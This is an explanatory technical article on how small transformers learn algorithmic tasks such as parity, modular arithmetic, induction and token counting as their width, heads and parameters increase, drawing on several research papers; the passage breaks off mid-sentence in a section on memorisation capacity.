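# Which algorithmic tasks small transformers learn as parameters and attention heads increase

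## Algorithmic tasks, the parts of a transformer, and how model size is counted

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, digits or single bits), turns each one into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a prediction, usually the next token. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, until the predictions match the data. Commercial models have billions of weights and learn from text so mixed that nobody can say exactly which skill a given sentence exercises. To study how ability depends on size, researchers therefore often train transformers with a few thousand to a few million weights on problems that have one correct answer. These small models often fail a task almost completely below some size and solve it above that size. But a model can grow by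 using longer lists of numbers, more layers, or more of the units called attention heads, and these changes have different effects.

An algorithmic task is one whose correct output follows from an exact rule, so a short program can generate as many examples as an experiment needs and check every answer without human labels. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same reasons for training small transformers on nested arithmetic, where researchers can also set the difficulty through the number of operands and the depth of nesting. The drawback is that such tasks are artificial. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) gave the same tasks to small transformers and to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. On long inputs, the large models failed at tasks that the small ones had learned,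 such as reporting the item at a given position, so results from models of one size can't be assumed to hold for the other.

### The recurring tasks

Modular addition adds numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. With modulus 10, 9 + 7 gives 6. Maximum and minimum return the largest and smallest numbers in a list, so for 7, 4, 9 they return 9 and 4. In the tasks used by Both and colleagues, such operations are nested, as in max(3, min(7, 4, 9)) = 4, and the model may write out the inner result before the outer one. A model that may write intermediate steps can solve a task as a series of smaller problems, so its results are not directly comparable with those of a model that must answer at once.

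Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. The string 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 has five, so the answer is "odd", usually written as 1, though some authors swap the labels. Flipping any single bit changes the answer. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, so parity has the highest sensitivity possible. By contrast, in majority, the task of deciding whether at least half the bits are ones, a single flip can change the answer only when the string is close to balanced.

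In sparse parity, the answer depends on only a few fixed positions, which the input doesn't identify, so the model has to infer them from many labelled examples. If the positions are the second and the fifth, the string above has a 0 and a 1 there, and the answer is again 1. Retrieval by index also depends on a particular position, but the input includes its address, which changes from one example to the next. For example, given e h f a d d d h and the address 4, counting from zero, the answer is d.

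In an induction task, the model has to search for the answer instead of being given its address. It takes the current token, finds that token's most recent earlier occurrence, and outputs the token that followed it. In the sequence c d c d b d c d b a c a, the last token is a, the previous a is two places earlier, and c follows it, so the answer is c. The k-hop version repeats this lookup k times, each time starting from the token just found. With two hops, the model goes on from that c to the previous c, at the seventh position, and returns the d that follows. Interpretability researchers have found a two-layer circuit for the single-hop task, called the induction head, in pretrained language models of many sizes.

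Raw accuracies on these tasks can mislead, because a model that ignores its input scores higher on some tasks than on others. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on parity and 12.5% on retrieval from an eight-letter alphabet. It scores 68% on three-hop induction over eight tokens, because most strings that short don't have enough earlier occurrences for three hops, so the right answer is "none". Altabaa and colleagues therefore report $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of the best constant answer, and they count a task as solved at 90% on that scale.

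### What a layer does

Each token enters a layer as a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width of the model. The layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

An attention head forms, for each position $i$, a weighted average over the positions of the input:

$$o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{h}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{h}\right)}$$

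Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $o_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. The head uses three learned weight matrices to compute a query $q_j=W_Qx_j$, a key $k_j=W_Kx_j$ and a value $v_j=W_Vx_j$ from the vector $x_j$ at each position. All three have $h$ components, where $h$ is the head dimension. The dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$ is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{h}$ keeps the scores from growing with $h$. The softmax then takes the exponential of each score, which makes it positive, and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. These weights form the attention pattern. In models that work from left to right, a causal mask limits both sums to positions up to $i$.

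If all scores are equal, the head outputs the plain average of the values, which is how a transformer counts. For example, if the values carry the bits 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 0, the output is 5/8. Retrieval needs the head to nearly copy the value at one position. This happens if one score out of eight exceeds the others by 5, because that position then receives about 95% of the weight.

After attention, an output matrix $W_O$ maps the heads' results back to width $d$. The feed-forward part then computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$ for each position separately, using the same weights at each. The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, usually to $4d$ components; $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero; $W_2$ maps the result back to $d$ components; and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, also learned in training. Each part adds its output to the vector it received,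 and layer normalisation rescales the vectors. For the parity of eight bits, one head can compute the fraction of ones, and the feed-forward part must then map the nine possible fractions, from 0/8 to 8/8, to answers that alternate between even and odd.

### Counting weights

A standard layer divides its width $d$ equally among $H$ heads, so each head has dimension $h=d/H$. Each head has $dh$ weights in each of its query, key and value matrices and another $dh$ in its share of the output matrix. That makes $4dh$ per head, or $4dhH=4d^2$ for all heads. The two feed-forward matrices have $4d^2$ weights each, or $8d^2$ together. The matrices in a layer of width 128 therefore have $12\times128^2=196{,}608$ weights. Biases and normalisation add roughly $13d$ parameters, under 1% at this width. Outside the layers, the embedding table stores one vector of width $d$ per vocabulary item, which adds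 few parameters when the vocabulary is ten digits and some brackets.

Splitting the same width into more heads leaves the weight count at $4d^2$, but each additional head of fixed dimension $h$ adds $4dh$ weights.

| Heads at width 128 | Head dimension | Attention weights | Weights in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 65,536 | 196,608 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | 196,608 |
| 8, same width split further | 16 | 65,536 | 196,608 |
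| 8, heads added | 32 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| 4, each at full width | 128 | 262,144 | 393,216 |

"More heads" can refer to two different experiments. Splitting a fixed width into more heads gives the layer more attention patterns, but each pattern uses shorter queries and keys, so it may distinguish fewer tokens. If accuracy still rises, the layer had too few patterns, and if it falls, the narrower heads are a likely cause. Adding heads increases both the number of patterns and the number of weights, so either could explain a gain.

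Both usages are common. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) defines a layer in which every head has its own full-width matrices, so an extra head adds $4d^2$ parameters, as in the last row of the table. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (Hsu and Xu, 2026) likewise sums the outputs of $H$ heads that all keep the same value dimension. Hsu and Xu contrast their work with an analysis by Adler, who fixes the total query and key dimensions and asks how many relationships between tokens a layer can memorise when that total is divided among more heads. Unless a theorem that two heads succeed where one fails also states how wide the heads must be, we can infer little from it about the effect of splitting one head into two half-width heads.

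Total size is similarly ambiguous. Altabaa and colleagues use three model sizes in some experiments: 2 layers of width 64 with 2 heads, 4 of width 128 with 4 heads, and 8 of width 256 with 8 heads. With the usual split, these have about 98,000, 786,000 and 6.3 million layer weights, and the head dimension stays at 32. Depth, width and the number of heads all double at each step, so if only the largest model solves a task, any of the three could be the reason. The model used by Both and colleagues instead applies a single block four times. At width 128 it has 196,608 layer weights, the same as an ordinary one-layer model, but it does as many layers of computation as an ordinary four-layer model with 786,432.

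### Representable, learnable, learned in this run

A small transformer may fail a task for one of three reasons. The first is a lack of capacity, which means that no setting of its weights gives the right answers and the task is not representable at that size. In the other two cases, the model has enough capacity, but training did not find suitable weights. Either training from random weights has little chance of finding them, so the task is not learnable under that procedure, or training often succeeds but this particular run failed.

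Parity is the standard example of a task that a transformer can represent but has trouble learning. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set by hand the weights of a transformer that computes parity with two layers, two heads and a width of 9. One head in the first layer averages the bits to get $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones. The feed-forward part uses this to mark position $k$. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other to even ones, and the difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd or even. The network classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000. Transformers trained from random weights did not learn the task.

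Much larger models fail as well. Altabaa and colleagues trained a transformer with 4 layers and width 256, about 3.1 million layer weights, on parity of eight bits. They ran it with five seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a run's random starting weights and data order) for 2,048 training steps, each of which updated the weights once using a batch of 256 examples. Accuracy on the training examples ended between 49.7% and 59.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Only 256 different strings of eight bits exist, and each came up about 2,000 times, so the model did not fail for lack of room to store a table of 256 entries. The runs were short, though, and longer ones might have ended differently, so calling a task "learnable" always assumes some amount of training.

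Whether a transformer can represent parity also depends on its position signal, the input length and the standard for a correct answer. Chiang and Cholak's network needs a position signal that depends on the length of the whole input, and its output moves closer to 50:50 as strings get longer. Kozachinskiy and colleagues avoid the length-dependent signal with a four-layer construction that also works under a causal mask, and they prove that no single-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length. A transformer needs much less for a fixed length of eight, where one average and a feed-forward part that separates nine values are enough. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, require the output to clear a fixed margin at all lengths. Under that rule, and with the small stabilising constant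 that ordinary implementations add to layer normalisation, they show that a transformer can compute only constant functions of arbitrarily long bit strings.

It is less clear why training misses the solution. Hahn and Rofin (2024) show in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that weights which fit a highly sensitive function must lie in a very steep valley of the training error, and that for parity the valley gets steeper as inputs lengthen. Kövér and colleagues add that a random starting point almost surely misses the region of weights that compute such functions. Their theorem does not settle what happens at eight bits, because it concerns inputs of unbounded length and also covers sparse parity, which small transformers sometimes learn at the lengths experimenters test. The form of the training data also matters. For parity over an unknown subset of bits, the gradient (the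 signal by which training adjusts the weights) can carry exponentially little information about which bits count. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that breaking the problem into a hierarchy of two-bit parities, learned one after another, removes this known obstacle.

Sparse parity also shows why a single training run is weak evidence about whether a model can learn a task. At each input length of 64 or more, Altabaa and colleagues did 25 runs, across five seeds and five training-set sizes, and at most one succeeded. A successful run shows that the architecture can represent the task at that length, but someone who tried only once could have seen a failure and wrongly concluded that it can't. For the same reason, the learning transition, the smallest model size at which a task is learned, is defined only for a given training setup, accuracy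 threshold and rule for combining seeds.

Whether a model succeeds at a task depends on the test. An in-distribution test uses fresh examples of the same kind and length as the training data. To prevent models from passing such a test by recall, Both and colleagues kept 100 of the 1,000 possible three-digit sequences out of all training equations and put at least one of them in every test equation. A test of generalisation to longer inputs is harder because it uses sequences longer than any the model saw in training. Altabaa and colleagues trained models on one-hop induction at lengths of 8 to 32 and tested them at lengths up to 256. Only 5 of 27 combinations of model size and position encoding produced a run that stayed accurate at every length tested.

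## The smallest model that learns a given task

To locate a learning transition, researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes and plot accuracy against the number of parameters. Both and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to these points. They define the transition as the size at which the curve reaches 80% of its final accuracy. If $x$ is model size, on whatever scale the curve uses, the standard form is

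$$A(x)=\frac{A_{\max}}{1+e^{-k(x-x_0)}}$$

Here $A_{\max}$ is the accuracy at which the curve levels off, $x_0$ is the size at which accuracy is half of that, and $k$ is the steepness. Setting $A(x)=0.8\,A_{\max}$ gives $x=x_0+\ln 4/k$, or about $x_0+1.39/k$. If two tasks have the same $x_0$, the one whose accuracy rises more gradually therefore has its transition at a larger size.

The threshold is also relative to the final accuracy. If a curve levels off at 60%, its transition is where accuracy reaches 48%, even though no model in the series solves the task. A transition size therefore means little without the largest models' accuracy. Averages over seeds can also mislead. Ten runs with a mean accuracy of 82% may all have scored 82%, or eight may have scored 100% and two 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. In the second case, a larger model might raise the mean only because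 more of its runs succeed.

### The setup

The nested expressions come from the ListOps dataset. The model writes out its intermediate results, so at each step it only has to find the innermost bracket and carry out one operation on a few digits. Differences between tasks therefore come mainly from the operations.

Both and colleagues give their repeated block a single attention head and vary its width from 8 to 362. By the formula $12d^2$, the block's matrices have 768 weights at the smallest width and about 1.57 million at the largest. At width 8, biases and normalisation add roughly another 100 parameters, and the embedding table adds 8 per symbol. These additions are a sizeable part of the total at width 8 but hardly matter at width 128. Because the number of matrix weights grows with the square of the width, halving the required number of parameters reduces the width by a factor of only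 1.4.

Testing on held-out three-digit sequences rules out recall of whole sequences, but a model could still reach high accuracy by memorising the sums of unordered triplets or of pairs. Suppose 3 7 1 is missing from the training data but 7 3 1 is there. Both have the same sum, so a model that ignores order can answer the first from what it stored about the second. Three distinct digits have six orderings, so if the researchers hold out a random tenth of the sequences without keeping reorderings together, almost every held-out sequence of distinct digits has a reordering in the training set. A model could also memorise the 100 sums of two digits and apply that table twice.

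### Which operations need larger models

Models learn maximum and minimum, the easiest operations, at the smallest sizes. The median (the middle value of a sorted list) and multiplication modulo a non-prime number come next. The hardest group contains modular addition, alternating addition, and multiplication modulo a prime. Alternating addition switches between plus and minus signs, so 7, 4, 9 gives 7 − 4 + 9 = 12, which is 2 modulo 10.

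Multiplication modulo 10 can lose information, unlike multiplication by a nonzero number modulo a prime, which only rearranges the possible answers, as adding a number does. Modulo 10, any number times 5 gives 0 or 5, and a single even factor makes the answer even.

Multiplication modulo 11 is the same as addition modulo 10 with the digits renamed, except that zero turns every product into zero. Every nonzero number modulo 11 is a power of 2, so multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. For example, 8 is $2^3$ and 5 is $2^4$ (since 16 leaves a remainder of 5), and their product is $2^7$, which leaves a remainder of 7. The powers repeat every ten steps, so the exponents add modulo 10. Renaming the symbols doesn't change how hard the task is, because a transformer with random starting weights has no information about which symbol stands for which number, so it makes sense that the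 two operations are in the same group.

### Program length as a measure of difficulty

One way to explain the order would be to measure each rule's complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a million zeros are far less complex than a million random digits. No algorithm can compute this length in general, because doing so would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Researchers can only find upper bounds, which are the lengths of programs known to produce the output. *The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) is a benchmark that asks language models for a short program that prints a given sequence.

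In the first (May 2025) version of their paper, Both and colleagues reported that the transition size grew nearly as the cube of program length. Under a cubic law, a rule whose program is twice as long would need about eight times as many parameters. The February 2026 version no longer includes this law, and the difficulty order gives good reasons to doubt it.

In Python, the maximum of three digits is `max(a,b,c)` and their sum modulo 10 is `(a+b+c)%10`. Both expressions have ten characters, yet addition needs a much larger model. The median, `sorted((a,b,c))[1]`, has eighteen characters and is easier than addition. These lengths depend on the language, and Python has a built-in function for the maximum. Theory guarantees only that changing the language shifts the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, whatever the task. That shift matters little for long programs, but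 for rules this short it can easily exceed the differences in length between them.

The two kinds of multiplication avoid this problem. `(a*b*c)%10` and `(a*b*c)%11` differ only in the constant, as they would in any other language, so program length can't explain why only the second is among the hardest tasks.

### How evenly the answers are distributed

The current version proposes instead that an operation is harder when its answers are more evenly distributed. If all digits are equally likely, every answer to modular addition is equally common, whereas the maximum of three digits is 9 in 27.1% of cases and 0 in only 0.1%. A model can therefore make early progress on the maximum by favouring large digits, but favouring particular answers doesn't help with addition.

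Entropy, $-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y$, measures how evenly the answers are spread, where $p_y$ is the share of cases with answer $y$. It is highest when all answers are equally common, so dividing by that maximum gives a scale on which 100% is perfectly even. The table shows this percentage for three independent, equally likely inputs, along with the best possible accuracy when guessing from none, one or two of them.

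| Operation on three inputs | Evenness of answers | Best guess, no inputs known | One known | Two known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum or minimum | 81% | 27.1% | 43.1% | 71.5% |
| Median | 95% | 14.8% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Multiplication modulo 10 | 77% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Multiplication modulo 11 | 96% | 24.9% | 24.9% | 24.9% |
| Addition or alternating addition modulo 10 | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

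The evenness of a task's answers predicts the smallest model size better than program length does. It ranks addition highest and separates multiplication modulo 10 from multiplication modulo 11, which would also score 100% if the inputs excluded zero. But it gets some of the order wrong. For example, multiplication modulo 10 needs a larger model than finding the maximum does, even though its answers are the least even of any task. The median is also easier to learn than multiplication modulo 11, though its answers are almost as even.

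The last column fits the order better. Two of the three digits are often enough to guess the maximum and less often enough to guess the median, but a model needs all three to predict the sum better than chance. Parity, which is addition modulo 2, likewise requires every input bit. This suggests that partial solutions may matter more than how evenly the answers are distributed, because a model that uses only some of its input can already improve on the maximum, and training can then build on that improvement. Still, with so few operations, a measure chosen after seeing the results can easily match the order by luck.

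Nesting may widen the gap between maximum and sum modulo 10. An outer maximum often takes inner maxima as inputs, which are already large, so its answers cluster even more strongly near 9. A sum modulo 10 stays uniformly distributed as long as at least one input is a uniformly distributed digit independent of the rest.

### Training on several operations at once

The model size a task requires also depends on what else the model learns, which measures of this kind leave out because they rate each task by itself. In experiments by Both and colleagues, models trained on a mix of addition, maximum and median learn addition with fewer parameters than models trained on addition alone. Across the pairings that help, the required size falls by a factor of 2 to 7. Other pairings leave it unchanged or increase it, so variety in the training data is not enough by itself to reduce the required size.

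It is surprising that training on extra tasks can reduce the model size needed, because a model that adds, finds maxima and finds medians does strictly more than one that only adds. The shortest program for all three operations is at least as long, apart from a small constant, as the shortest one for addition. If each task simply used up some of a model's capacity, adding tasks should raise the size at which models start to learn.

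The result also shows something about capacity. Let $N_{\text{rep}}$ be the smallest size at which a task is representable, and $N_{\text{learn}}$ the smallest size at which training finds a solution. Then

$$N_{\text{rep}}(\text{addition})\le N_{\text{rep}}(\text{mixture})\le N_{\text{learn}}(\text{mixture})<N_{\text{learn}}(\text{addition})$$

Weights that solve the whole mixture of tasks also solve addition, and training can only find solutions that the architecture can represent. Experiments show that models can learn the mixture at a smaller size than they need to learn addition alone. The size at which models start to learn addition alone is therefore larger than the minimum needed to represent it. Where mixing cuts the required size sevenfold, a model at the original transition is at least seven times larger than it needs to be for addition.

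This argument works only if the experiment measures the mixed model's accuracy on addition separately. Suppose the three operations are equally common and overall accuracy is 80%. The model could be getting every maximum and median right but only 40% of additions.

The saving is less certain for a set of permutation tasks, which involve rearranging items. The main text gives a factor of 5 to 6, but an appendix caption compares models of 1,100 and 1,900 parameters, a factor of 1.7. These factors cannot both describe the same pair of transitions. If the permutation models have the same design as the others, 1,100 and 1,900 parameters correspond to widths of about 8 and 11, at the bottom of the range. The caption may therefore compare two sample models instead of two transitions, or 1,100 parameters may be the size of the smallest model trained. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the permutation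 tasks are evidence that there is a saving, but not of how large it is.

Mixing also has a drawback, because with a fixed number of training examples, each added task leaves fewer for the others. The Decoder's *researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes experiments by Huang and colleagues in which frequent, simple tasks crowd rare ones out of small models. Maximum and median are also simple, but they help small models learn addition instead of crowding it out, which suggests that the three operations share something that a small model needs to learn only once.

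### What addition gains from maximum and median

The most likely candidate is a representation of the digits as numbers. Each digit starts training with a random embedding vector, so the vector for 7 is no closer to the vector for 8 than to the vector for 2. To find a maximum or a median, a model must represent the order of the digits. Training on addition alone encourages this much less, because a model can also memorize the sums as unrelated facts.

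The embeddings fit this explanation. Both and colleagues find number-like structure in the digit vectors of jointly trained models, and little sign of it in models trained only on addition. The jointly trained models also clearly separate even digits from odd ones. Neither maximum nor median depends on whether a digit is even, so this distinction presumably comes from the addition examples. Because 10 is even, the sum modulo 10 is odd exactly when an odd number of the digits are odd. Knowing which digits are odd therefore narrows the ten possible answers to five.

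The addition-only model also depends more on its feed-forward part than the jointly trained model, which makes more use of attention. According to Both and colleagues, the whole pattern is evidence that the addition-only models might be memorising.

Number-like vectors could save parameters by reducing the number of cases a model has to tell apart. Suppose the attention head averages the vectors of three digits and the feed-forward part turns the average into an answer. If the vectors have no structure, the average shows only which three digits were present, and the feed-forward part has to distinguish 220 combinations. If the vectors are evenly spaced along a line in numerical order, the average gives the sum directly, and mapping the 28 possible sums, from 0 to 27, to ten answers is a much smaller job. Trained models need not work this way, and the evidence from embeddings is only a correlation,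 so the structure could be a by-product of successful learning.

#### A shuffled addition table

As a more direct test, Both and colleagues also remove the numerical structure by training on a shuffled table for addition modulo 10. The table has 100 entries, and each of the ten answers occurs ten times. Shuffling keeps every answer equally common but breaks the link between the answer and the size of the digits, so knowing the order of the digits no longer helps. If maximum and median help only because they give the model more varied practice, they should help with the shuffled table too.

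Joint training helps much less when the addition table is shuffled, but the size of the difference is unclear. The paper's text gives the mixed model's accuracy on shuffled addition as 60%, while several figure captions give about 20%. Adjusted for guessing, which would score 10%, these become 56% and 11%, so the model may have memorised a good part of the shuffled table or almost none of it. Both figures are well short of solving the task, so the conclusion that joint training helps through numerical structure still holds. Only the lower figure would support a claim that the mixed model cannot memorise the table.

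Shuffled addition is also a problem for evenness as a measure of difficulty. Its answers are as evenly distributed as those of ordinary addition, so evenness predicts no difference between the two. Partial information does worse, because it predicts that shuffled addition should be slightly easier. Each row of the ordinary table contains every answer once, so knowing one digit doesn't help, but a shuffled row usually contains some answer two or three times, so knowing one digit helps a little. Program length failed on multiplication but predicts this case correctly, because ordinary addition has a very short rule, while an arbitrary shuffle has none and needs up to about 307 bits to write down.

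Even 307 bits is not much for these models to store. The models in the shuffled-addition experiments have about 20,000 to 240,000 parameters, so the table requires less than one bit for every sixty parameters of the smallest. This doesn't establish how many bits a transformer can store per parameter, but the models are unlikely to fail here for lack of storage.

#### Teaching the operations in order

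The strongest evidence comes from an experiment by Both and colleagues that changes the order of training. They take a model that is too small to learn addition when trained only on addition, train it first on maximum and median, and then switch to addition alone. The model then reaches more than 95% accuracy on addition. Without the first stage, it reaches about 15%, barely better than guessing.

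The architecture and number of parameters are the same in both cases, so the small model always had enough capacity for addition but had lacked a suitable starting point. This result also avoids the problem with averages over a mixture, because the final stage contains only addition.

The curriculum result also narrows down why joint training helps. In a mixture, the other operations could help by steadying the training signal for addition at every step. In the curriculum, training on them ends before addition begins, so whatever helps must already be in the weights. Digit vectors in numerical order are one candidate, though the attention and feed-forward weights also carry over from the first stage and may contribute.

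The model size at which a task is learned therefore depends on the training history as well as the task. The same model can be too small to learn addition from random weights but large enough if it starts from weights that already handle maximum and median. This matters for predicting which skills a larger model will gain, because changing the training data can have the same effect as making the model several times larger.

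### One head and one repeated block

The absolute sizes depend heavily on the model's design. Both and colleagues count the weights of their repeated block only once, so an ordinary four-layer transformer that needed the same width for a task would have its transition at four times the size.

Ratios between tasks are safer because a constant factor cancels out, but the factor may not be constant. An ordinary model can use one layer to find the innermost bracket and another to carry out the operation. In a model with a repeated block, the same weights must do both, so a task that needs several different processing steps may require extra width. This problem should least affect comparisons between operations in the same position within the same kind of expression.

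The single head allows only one attention pattern each time the block runs, which suits some operations better than others. For the maximum, the head can give larger digits higher scores. If each step up in value raises the score by 3, then between an 8 and a 9, the 9 receives about 95% of the weight, so the head nearly finds the answer without the feed-forward part. For a sum, equal weights are enough to combine the digits, but the feed-forward part must then wrap the total around at 10. The median is harder, because a score that only rises or only falls with a digit's value can't pick out the middle one. With several heads, a model could find the largest and smallest digits at the same time, which might make the median easier relative to addition.

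With one head, the head dimension equals the width, so increasing the width lengthens the digit vectors, queries and keys, and also enlarges the feed-forward part. A transition at a certain width therefore does not show which of these increases the smaller models needed.

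## Width: storing tables, counts and associations

The length of a model's vectors limits how many items it can keep apart while processing an input, and the number of weights limits how much it can retain from training. Doubling the width doubles the length of each vector but quadruples the matrix weights in a layer, so a model can reach the first limit long before the second.

### How many items a vector can keep apart

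Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, and a space of width $d$ has room for at most $d$ mutually orthogonal vectors. At width 4, the tokens a, b, c and d can have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The sum of three a's and two b's is (3, 2, 0, 0). Its dot product with the vector for a is 3, whatever other tokens are in the sum, so a model can recover each count exactly.

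A fifth token must have a nonzero dot product, or overlap, with at least one of the others. In wide models the overlaps can be small. By the Welch bound, a standard result in geometry, any $m$ vectors of length one include a pair whose dot product has a size of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}$$

For 128 tokens at width 64, this is about 0.09. If a task can still be solved with overlaps up to some fixed size, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with the width.

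Overlaps of 0.09 hardly matter when the model only has to identify one token, because the right token scores 1 and the wrong ones score close to 0. They matter much more in a sum. Suppose a token occurs twice among 100, and the other 98 are all copies of a token that overlaps with it by 0.09. The dot product then gives about 11 instead of 2. If the 98 tokens differ and their overlaps have random signs, most of the error cancels, but the remaining error is typically about 0.9, which is often enough to make the count round to the wrong whole number.

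The same arithmetic applies to associations in the weights. A simple way to link each key vector $k_i$ (of length one) to an answer vector $u_i$ is to add up one small matrix per pair:

$$W=\sum_i u_i k_i^{\top},\qquad Wk_j=u_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,u_i$$

With orthogonal keys, the last sum is zero and the matrix returns exactly the right answer, but at most $d$ keys can be orthogonal. With more keys, the output also contains parts of other answers, which would make a count wrong. A lookup still works as long as the right answer remains the strongest, so a matrix can store a table with many more than $d$ entries.

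### Counting how often a token occurs

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the model reads a sequence and returns the number of times its last token occurs. The paper proves that one layer with one head is enough if the width is at least the number of different tokens, because each token can then have its own dimension.

For the sequence a b a c a at width 4, a head with equal attention scores outputs the share of each token, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). The layer adds this to the last token's vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), which gives (1.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0). The feed-forward part can subtract 1 from each component and replace negative numbers with zero, which leaves (0.6, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying 0.6 by the length, 5, gives 3, the number of times a appears. If the length varies, the model also needs a position signal, because repeating the sequence doubles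 the count without changing the shares.

The method fails when tokens have to share dimensions. At width 2, four tokens could have the vectors a = (1, 0), b = (−1, 0), c = (0, 1) and d = (0, −1). The sequences a b a and c d a then have the same average, (1/3, 0), and the same last token. The layer must give the same output for both, even though a occurs twice in the first and once in the second. Other vectors would avoid this collision, but Yehudai and colleagues prove that, for any choice of vectors, some sequences of $n$ tokens produce an error at least on the order of $\sqrt n$ once the vocabulary is at least twice the width.

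#### Counting without a dimension for each token

A narrower transformer can count using attention weights instead. The head gives a high score $T$ to every copy of the last token and a score of 0 to everything else. If the token occurs $c$ times, each copy receives an attention weight of about $1/c$. A marker on the last position lets the head pass this weight to the feed-forward part, which converts $1/c$ into $c$. The token vectors only have to be distinguishable, so the width can grow only as the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

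This route needs large scores and a large feed-forward part. Suppose a token occurs twice among 100. With $T=5$, the other 98 tokens take enough attention that each copy gets a weight of 0.376, which converts to a count of 2.66. With $T=10$, the count is 2.004. High counts are also harder to convert accurately, because 1/99 and 1/100 differ by only 0.0001. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a feed-forward part whose units replace negative numbers with zero needs a number of units proportional to $n$ to make this conversion precisely enough. The proof gives a rate of growth but no usable constant, so it does not rule out counting among 100 tokens at width 64, where the usual feed-forward part has 256 units.

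Their bound for deeper networks is weak at the widths they tested. If many token vectors share a small space, two of them must lie close together, and the network has to turn the tiny difference between them into a large difference in the count. For $m$ vectors of length at most $R$ in $d$ dimensions, the bound on the distance between the closest pair is $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$. Two such vectors can never be more than $2R$ apart, so the bound adds information only if $m$ exceeds $2^d$. At width 16, this requires a vocabulary of more than 65,536 tokens. The theorem therefore can't explain why a model of width 16 would have trouble with 32 or 64 tokens.

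A different argument applies to the harder task of reporting the count of the most frequent token. Suppose each half of a sequence lists distinct tokens. The highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't, so a one-layer model has to carry a description of the whole first half to the final position. Yehudai and colleagues show that the product of width, number of heads and bits of numerical precision must therefore be at least on the order of the smaller of $n$ and $m$. A second layer removes this bottleneck, because information no longer has to pass through a single vector.

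#### What trained models do

Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers of width 16, 32 and 64 on sequences of 50, 100 and 200 tokens, with vocabularies of 16 to 512, and ran each experiment five times. The task was to output the count of every token in the vocabulary, which is closer to keeping a full set of counts than the single-token task is. Errors rose as the vocabulary grew, and once the vocabulary was much larger than the width, the models were no more accurate than always predicting the average count, $n/m$. Wider models handled larger vocabularies.

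Yehudai and colleagues describe the result as a sharp transition where vocabulary size equals width, but they also report a steady decline in performance, which gradually increasing overlap would produce. Their error measure also contributes to the rise in error. It divides the average error by the average count, which is only 0.2 with 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 512, so a 10% error means being off by a fiftieth of an occurrence. At width 64 and length 100, more layers and heads also reduced the errors and delayed the failure, so width was not the only factor, but performance still declined in every configuration.

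Some questions about counts need far less width. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer models without a feed-forward part to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros, with any number of twos mixed in as noise. They give weights that solve the task at width 1 with a single one-dimensional head, despite a vocabulary of eight tokens. If the head ignores the twos and gives ones the value +1 and zeros the value −1, its average is positive exactly when there are more ones than zeros.

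Training from random weights did not reach that minimal solution. At width 32 with 16 heads, training almost always gave near-perfect accuracy, so most of that width made success more reliable but was not needed to represent the answer. These models also handled strings with 151 to 200 ones and as many zeros, though no training string had more than 100 of either. But the models of Yehudai and colleagues failed on sequences longer than those in training. A majority depends only on the proportions of ones and zeros, which an average gives directly, while an exact count also depends on length.

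Zsámboki and colleagues describe earlier work by Behrens and colleagues, who looked for the smallest one-layer, one-head models that learn to report token counts. Behrens and colleagues proposed two families of solutions, one that compares tokens with each other and one that keeps an inventory of the possible tokens. These resemble the two constructions above. Zsámboki and colleagues point out that nobody had yet shown from the trained models' internal workings that they use either solution.

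### How much the weights can store

For tables and facts, the relevant limit is the total number of weights. Researchers estimate it by giving a model more material than it can memorise and dividing the amount it retains, in bits, by its number of parameters. Choosing one of 26 equally likely answers takes $\log_2 26=4.70$ bits. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 1, it has stored all 4.70 bits. If it gives it a probability of one half, it has stored 3.70. In general, a model that assigns probability $p_i$ to the right answer for example $i$, out of $V$ possible answers, has stored

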